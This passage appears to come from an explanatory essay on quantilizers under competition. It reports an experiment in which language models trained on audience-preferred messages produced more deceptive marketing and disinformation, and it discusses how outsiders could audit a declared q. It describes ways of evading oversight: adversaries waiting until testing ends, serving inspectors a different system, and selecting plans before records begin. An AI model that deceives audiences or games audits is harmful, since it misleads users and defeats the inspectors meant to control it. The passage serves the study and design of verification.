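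Competitors might also change the base distribution on purpose. Suppose a land-management system draws its plans from proposals that contractors submit. A contractor who supplies a tenth of the proposals, all with exaggerated benefits for insects, could fill the entire top tenth. A 0.1-quantilizer would then always choose one of that contractor's proposals. Testing may not reveal the problem because, as Demski and Garrabrant point out, adversaries have a reason to wait until testing is over before manipulating a system.

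#### An experiment with competing language models

El and Zou tested what happens when language models learn from whatever wins over an audience. They had two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, write sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates, and social media posts about news stories. Each task had 1,024 training examples and another 1,024 for testing.

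For each training example, a model wrote two versions of a message. GPT-4o mini played 20 people with different personalities and wrote what each person thought of the two versions and which they preferred. The researchers trained the model on the version the majority preferred. In a second method, called text feedback, they also trained it to predict what these people thought. GPT-4o then checked the test messages for problems such as false claims about a product.

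The next table gives results for text feedback. The gain is the trained model's win rate against its untrained version, minus 50 percentage points.

| Task and problem | Model | Gain in win rate | Messages with the problem, before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, misrepresentation | Qwen | 0.5 | 0.91% → 1.27% |
| Sales, misrepresentation | Llama | 5.9 | 2.28% → 2.60% |
| Elections, disinformation | Qwen | 3.0 | 5.70% → 7.23% |
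| Elections, disinformation | Llama | 4.9 | 5.08% → 6.41% |
| Social media, disinformation | Qwen | 7.5 | 1.66% → 4.79% |
| Social media, disinformation | Llama | 2.4 | 7.78% → 5.53% |

El and Zou also measured populist rhetoric and encouragement of unsafe behaviour, and both rose for each model. Harmful content increased in nine of the ten combinations of model and problem, even though the models were instructed to stay truthful. The exception was Llama's social media disinformation, which fell even as its posts became more popular, so greater popularity does not always require more falsehood.

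The paper's abstract pairs a 6.3 percent gain in sales with a 14 percent rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. The method that produced the 6.3 percent gain raised misrepresentation by 5.7 percent, from 2.28 to 2.41 percent of pitches. The abstract's election figures likewise combine one model's gain in votes with another model's increase in harmful content.

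El and Zou checked one result with human readers. People preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons (56 percent), so the gain in sales appeal was real.

The experiment also suggests that training on selected messages can exceed the limit that holds for selection alone. Choosing the better of two drafts can at most double how often any kind of message appears. Qwen's disinformation nearly tripled, from about 17 posts in 1,024 to about 49. The counts are small, and the text feedback may have contributed to the increase, but training on the winning posts without that feedback also more than doubled the rate. Developers who train a model to imitate a quantilizer's choices should therefore measure the result rather than assume that the 1/q limit still holds.

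El and Zou trained each model only once, against an audience that did not change, and no rival adapted. Their results show that one step of competitive selection can make behaviour worse. They don't show how fast behaviour would keep drifting over many steps, and neither model had a welfare objective or used a quantilizer.

#### Freezing the base

Developers could stop the drift by never updating the base distribution. The quantilizer would then become less competitive each year, since its base would give little or no probability to new methods. The fixed base would also preserve the moral views of the people who supplied the plans, even if most planners later opposed factory farming.

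A slower but safer approach would be to add new plans only after people had written and reviewed them without help from an optimizing system. Reviewers would have to know how each plan was made, which will become harder as planners use AI for more of their work.

### What could hold a limit in place

Some developers have recently accepted costs for safety. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that a company can start a "Race to the Top" by adopting a responsible practice that attracts staff. When job candidates turn down other companies and give the practice as their reason, those companies become more interested in it. In the model of a developer's choice, this lowers b, because a company that chooses a smaller q then loses some staff or customers. If b halves, the preferred q doubles.

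Amodei also announced in his essay that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027. He calls the delay very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and says that no incident prompted it (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, since other research at the company continued. Lifland (2026), who reported the estimate in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks it is slightly too low. Waiting periods before companies can use a new model for AI research look more effective. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used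 the same group's model and estimated that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days.

One company's restraint thus shows that voluntary limits are possible under competition, but limiting one activity has little effect if the work can continue in other ways. A developer could likewise keep q at 0.1 and regain the lost performance by using a more aggressive base distribution. According to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, Anthropic has said that a pause would hold only if the leading companies took part and could credibly show that they had slowed down. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, made a similar point to Fortune (2026), calling for "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions.

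In the two-developer example, each developer gains 1.4b by cutting q from 0.1 to 0.01, so an agreement on q needs an expected penalty above 1.4b to deter violations. The fine must exceed 2.8b if inspectors catch half of all violations, and 140b if they catch one in a hundred. Better inspection therefore allows much smaller fines, which is particularly important where a company could go bankrupt before paying a very large one.

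A binding rule would also have to limit the chance of a drastic plan directly, or fix both q and the base distribution. A minimum q alone would encourage developers to train the base on whatever wins. A national rule would leave foreign systems free to grow faster. Lifland similarly argues that making the risk from AI development very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China, and so probably requires an international agreement.

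#### Whether outsiders could verify q

Nobody can determine q from a system's choices alone, because q describes how those choices relate to a base distribution. Suppose a system always gives insects at least 4.5 percent of the budget and averages 5.5 percent. It could be a 0.01-quantilizer based on the worked allocation's planners, or a system with q = 1 that exactly copies a more generous group of planners.

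An inspector with access to the base distribution and the ranking could easily check q. Ten test plans could expose a developer who claimed a q of 0.1 but used 0.01, because all ten would fall in the top 1 percent. If q were really 0.1, each plan would have a one in ten chance of falling there, and ten independent choices would have a one in ten billion chance of all doing so.

The developer might still run one system for the inspector and another for customers. To prevent this, inspectors could require a record of each decision made for customers, including all the candidate plans, their scores and the random number used to select one. If a system generates 1,000 plans and is supposed to pick randomly from the best 100, an inspector can confirm that the chosen plan was among those 100 and that the random number selected it. The inspector should supply the random number, because a developer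 could try several and keep the one that selects the highest-scoring plan.

Selection before the record begins would be harder to catch. If a developer secretly generates 10,000 plans and records only the best 1,000, a declared q of 0.1 is really 0.01. Inspectors could detect this by rerunning the planning model with the same prompt and random seeds, which requires access to the model. Amodei proposes that all frontier companies have embedded evaluators with roughly the access of employees, and these evaluators could run the check. Anthropic has begun working with evaluators of this kind, and Lifland supports making them mandatory.

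Even a perfect rerun would confirm only that the system followed its stated procedure. The planning model might still have become more extreme through training on competitors' plans. To detect that, an independent body would need to keep an early version of the base distribution and compare how often it and the current version propose plans that take most resources away from people. If the current version proposes them ten times as often, a declared q of 0.1 allows as much risk as a q of 0.01 did with the early one.
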